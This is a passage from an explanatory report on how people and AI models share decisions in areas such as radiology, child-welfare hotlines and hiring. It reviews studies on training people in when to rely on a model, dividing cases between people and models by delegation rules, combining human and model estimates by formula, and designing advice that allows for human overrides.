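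The half of the trainees who wrote correct rules scored 62.8 out of 100, compared with 53.5 for the other half, but they may have been more able or more careful to begin with. Trainees overall scored 58.2, about the same as an untrained group, which scored 57.6. This comparison slightly favors the untrained group, who could see the AI's answers before deciding.

Even the trainees with correct rules made little use of them, although their own rules were on the screen beside each question. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so it would have answered 47% correctly if the trainees had handed questions over at random. It correctly answered 53% of the questions they gave it, which is within the margin of error of chance. The trainees did better on the questions they kept for themselves.

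In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find the rules instead of relying on trainees as before. The software searched records of earlier decisions for groups of cases where people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did, and a language model described each group in words. Trainees worked through an example from each group and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the group's description and saw how accurate people and the AI were on such cases. At the end, they repeated the examples they had got wrong.

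The researchers tested the training on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, untrained | 77.2% | 75.0% |
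| People with AI, trained | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, untrained | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain. For every hundred photographs, untrained people made about two more detrimental overrides than corrective ones, while trained people made about four more corrective overrides than detrimental ones. Trained people also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8.

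It is less clear that the training helped by teaching people where the AI fails. Other participants got simpler training, with examples and feedback but no descriptions of the groups, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this wasn't significantly better than no training and conclude that familiarity with the task doesn't explain their result. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance.

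Training did not help people answering the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already had a good idea of when to doubt it. All participants in both tasks, trained or not, had also read a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

Errors can be hard to describe usefully. In the traffic-light task, the summary gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. A person trying to find out whether a photograph contains a light can't tell which group it belongs to, so she can at most infer that the AI often overlooks lights. A hotline worker, by contrast, can usually find out whether a family is new to the county before she decides.

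Telling people when to use the AI didn't replace the training. Some untrained participants saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell into one of the groups. The recommendations produced no significant gain on the traffic lights and may have lowered accuracy on the questions, where they also added about six seconds to each answer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes a lighter approach, in which developers tell users how the AI performs on particular kinds of case.

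### Outcomes that come late or never

In the experiments with students, feedback came within seconds and was always correct. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice can take years to appear, and that someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Some scores predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. If a family is left alone, such a score can't be proved wrong until the two years are over. By then, a hotline worker will have handled thousands of other reports and forgotten why she doubted this one.

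Because of selective labels, the outcomes people see can also mislead them. Suppose a hotline's model makes 100 errors, of which 50 are high scores for safe families and 50 are low scores for children in danger, and the workers follow it every time. Investigations will expose all 50 false alarms. The workers learn of a missed child only if someone calls again, which happens for, say, ten of the 50. They see five false alarms for every missed child and conclude that the model's scores run too high, although it errs equally often in both directions.

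If workers respond by overriding high scores, they will screen out some children who are in danger. Nobody will investigate the reports they screen out, so they also won't see the outcomes that could have corrected them. The agency could prevent this by investigating a small random sample of the reports that workers would otherwise screen out, and telling the workers what it finds.

### When the model changes

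An update can make what people have learned about a model wrong, because a new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should update models in ways that fit what users have come to expect, because users learn over many interactions what a system does well.

The reviewer who has learned that her model is unreliable for new families decides those ten cases herself and gets eight right. She follows the model in the other 190, where it is right 175 times, so together they get 183 of 200 right. The developers then release a version that is right in 184 cases instead of 180, because it gets all ten new families right but makes one more error among the rest. If she keeps deciding about new families herself, she and the model will get 182 right, one fewer than before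 the update and two fewer than if she followed the new model every time.

Updates can also remove signs that people have learned to look for. GPT-4.5 occasionally gave up its position while talking with a student. It did so in about 119 conversations, and in all but one of them it had been defending a wrong answer. A student who noticed this pattern could have treated it as a reliable warning that the model was wrong. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5. GPT-5 also had to defend wrong answers, but it never gave up its position in 702 conversations.

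## Dividing cases between people and models

Confidence scores, forced pauses and feedback all leave people to choose which recommendations to reject. An agency can remove that choice in most cases with a *delegation rule*, which sends each case to the model alone, to a person who doesn't see the model's output, or to a person who does. Nobody then has to spot individual errors, but the agency has to know which kinds of case the model tends to handle better and which kinds a person does.

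### Which X-rays a radiologist should read

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their radiologist experiment to calculate the best rule for chest X-rays. Given the model's prediction for a patient, the rule picks whichever of the three options has the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the dollar cost of missing a finding. Decision loss counts wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up in units of missed findings. The radiologists' choices implied that they typically considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, whether or not the radiologist saw the model's prediction, and assumed that the model cost nothing to use.

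Nobody knows m, the cost of a miss, so the researchers tried a wide range of values. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. An unassisted radiologist makes errors equivalent to about 12 misses per 100 patients, or $12 per patient at $100 a miss. The model's errors cost roughly as much, so a radiologist's $10 reading would have to prevent most of them to be worthwhile.

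The more harm a missed finding does, the more cases radiologists should take, up to 51%. They should read most of these without seeing the model's prediction. When the model was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its predictions, but unassisted radiologists did best when it was uncertain. Seeing the predictions didn't save time either, so an assisted radiologist was seldom the best option.

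The rule that minimises errors would save about $4.90 per patient and make fewer errors than having an unassisted radiologist read every X-ray. It would save money because no radiologist would read 49% of the cases.

The shares would be very different if radiologists combined the predictions with their own information correctly. Seeing a prediction would then never make their decisions worse on average, so every case worth a radiologist's time would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. If each miss costs $10,000, that would be 79% of cases. The model would decide the other 21%, where a radiologist who reasoned correctly would reach the same decision.

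The researchers calculated the result for actual radiologists directly from the radiologists' decisions, so it doesn't depend on the estimates of how radiologists update their beliefs. But no radiologist worked under the rule, and the researchers appear to have derived the rule and measured its benefits on the same 324 patients, which tends to make a rule look better than it is.

The rule also considers one finding at a time. A model may predict with high confidence that a patient's lungs are clear but give an uncertain prediction about her heart. A radiologist still has to read the X-ray, so the hospital saves little or no time. The experiment included few patients with very high predicted probabilities, so it provides much stronger support for letting the model clear healthy patients than for letting it diagnose sick ones.

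### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiologist experiment, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol made a broader proposal in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three ways of dividing the work:

- The software first prepares the patient's background from the medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
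- The radiologist makes the diagnosis first, and the software then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- The software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could vary whether software or doctors read X-rays first. A trauma centre, for example, might have the software go first overnight but have doctors go first when it is teaching trainees.

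Only the third arrangement is a delegation rule. The first two divide the work within each case, so people still have to check what the software produces. If the software leaves something important out of a patient's background, the radiologist may have no reason to look for it. Having the doctor diagnose the case first protects her diagnosis from the software's influence, but she still has to check the draft report.

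The editorial's argument rests mainly on disappointing results from using AI to assist doctors. Rajpurkar says that radiologists don't know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. Topol points to several recent studies in which doctors gained less from generative AI than expected, though he thinks it is too early for a definitive verdict. Such results give hospitals a reason to try something else, but they don't show that separate roles work better. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. Their proposal and the delegation analysis share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

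### Asking people first and combining by formula

When a model or an unassisted person decides a case alone, any information that only the other has goes unused. An agency can avoid this by recording the person's probability estimate before she sees any advice, then using a formula to combine it with the model's. This keeps her from giving the model too much or too little weight. If the agency fits the formula to past cases for which it has both estimates and the correct answer, the formula also accounts for evidence that the person and the model share.

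The calculation for radiologists who reason correctly also shows roughly what a formula could achieve if the radiologists reported their beliefs honestly. But a formula saves no time on cases where it needs a person's judgment. It can also do harm if it leaves out something people notice, which may be why the rule Kong and colleagues simulated lowered accuracy with Llama.

People may also stop reporting honestly once they know how the formula works. Suppose it averages the doctor's probability with the model's, and patients get a follow-up if the average is above 50%. A doctor believes a patient has a 60% chance of disease and expects the model's estimate to be 30%. If she reports 60%, the average is 45% and the patient goes home, so she has a reason to report 90%, which raises the average to 60%. When many doctors do this, the agency will find that their reports are exaggerated and give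 them less weight, which encourages them to exaggerate more.

Agarwal and colleagues leave strategic reporting for future work, but the bonus in their experiment suggests a partial remedy. The bonus depended on how close radiologists' own probabilities were to the experts' diagnoses, so honest reports gave them the best chance of winning it. A hospital could pay for accuracy in the same way if it could establish the correct diagnoses, but doctors who care more about a patient's follow-up than about the bonus would still have a reason to exaggerate.

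### Advice that allows for overrides

An agency that wants people to keep the final decision can instead design the advice around how people will respond to it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Someone who used only the job or only the personality type could have been right at most 76% of the time.

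The standard algorithm recommended hiring an applicant if at least half of all applicants with the same personality type were good. The "complementary" version left the engineers out of this calculation, because people were likely to hire them without help. A third version gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types, so people decided those cases alone.

| Advice | Right decisions | Recommendations overridden |
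|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Standard | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Withheld for two types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The complementary version differed from the standard one only in recommending that applicants of one personality type be rejected. This was bad advice for engineers of that type, but participants could see that they were engineers and override it. It was better advice for sales and communications applicants, whom participants needed help judging. The design moved the algorithm's errors to cases where people could recognise them. Participants followed the standard version more often even though it was worse, so an agency that judged the two algorithms by how often staff followed them would have chosen the standard one.

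The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool. About 35% of the people who started the survey failed a comprehension test and did not take part. An employer rarely knows what its managers notice in an interview. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an employer could train the algorithm on cases where unassisted managers made mistakes, provided that managers tend to accept advice then. It could also vary the recommendations at random and measure which ones improve the results.

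*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies what happens when people follow only some of the steps in a plan. Suppose a model recommends a drug that is safe only with weekly blood tests, and then recommends the tests. A doctor who follows each recommendation 80% of the time, regardless of whether she followed the last one, will give 16% of her patients the drug without ordering the tests. If she won't follow the plan reliably, the model should recommend a simpler treatment. In one of the paper's invented examples, the ideal plan does worse than no advice unless people follow at least 95% of the steps.

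The loss from failing to allow for overrides depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. In a simulated choice of drug doses, the loss was up to 6.5% of the achievable benefit when doctors who ignored the advice always gave a low dose, and almost zero when they always gave a high one.

Under this theory, there is no reason to adjust the advice when each decision stands alone. This seems to contradict the hiring experiment, but the results differ because Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mostly treat overrides as unrelated to any private information. If a hotline worker ignores 20% of recommendations at random, the best advice is still the recommendation most likely to be right. But if she mostly ignores advice about families she knows well, the agency can tailor the model to the other families.

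Some field evidence supports adjusting advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for items that fold or compress. Changing the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to override them reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Packing is an easier case than child welfare, though, because a worker can see whether the goods fit.

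### Finding out where people do better

Designing a good delegation rule requires knowing which kinds of cases people handle better than the model. In a field experiment with a car-parts retailer, also cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, perhaps because the algorithm had little past data on them, and lowered it for products in decline. The retailer could let merchants override only for products with growing sales, although it would have to test whether they behaved the same way under that rule.

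People can also use what they know about where a model fails to help write the rule for dividing cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in content moderation in which people set such rules before the model goes into use, instead of reacting to each output. This spares them from judging every recommendation, but they still have to know where the model is reliable. In the experiment described earlier, in which people could hand questions to an AI, even those who had written down correct rules did hardly better than chance at choosing which questions to hand over.

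Finding out where the model is reliable also takes time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies rules that rely on experts' evaluations of an AI system's work and either release its answer or pass the case to an expert. It derives a minimum amount of human effort that such rules require, so automation can't completely remove the need for checking.

The hospital still needs to compare radiologists with the model after the rule takes effect. If the model clears half of all X-rays alone, nobody learns whether a radiologist would have read them better. A new scanner or a software update could make the rule wrong without anyone noticing. The hospital can guard against this by sending radiologists a random sample of the cases the model would otherwise decide.

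The selective labels problem would make it harder for child-welfare hotlines and bail courts to write a rule for dividing cases. A hotline that let its model screen out low-scoring reports without human review would also lose what the caller told the worker, unless someone recorded it in a form the model could use.

### Skill and attention

Dividing the cases changes the mix that people see. If the model took 49% of the patients in the radiologist experiment and nearly all of them were healthy, a given abnormality would appear in almost 30% of the remaining patients, compared with about 15% of the original group. A radiologist who knew this might become more suspicious or more careful. The delegation analysis assumes that she would read these cases as she did when they were mixed with easy ones, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations about difficulty may change.

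The radiologist might also lose skills she no longer uses. After years of reading only doubtful X-rays, she would have less practice at recognising normal ones, which she would need to do if the model failed. But she would have no prediction to rely on in the cases she did read, so she might stay more alert than an assisted radiologist. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, since nobody worked under the rule for months or years. The pilots that Rajpurkar and Topol propose could find out, if they ran long enough and regularly tested radiologists without the software.

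The random sample of easy cases would also keep radiologists in practice. If the hospital mixed these cases in without labelling them, radiologists couldn't assume that every X-ray they received was difficult for the model.
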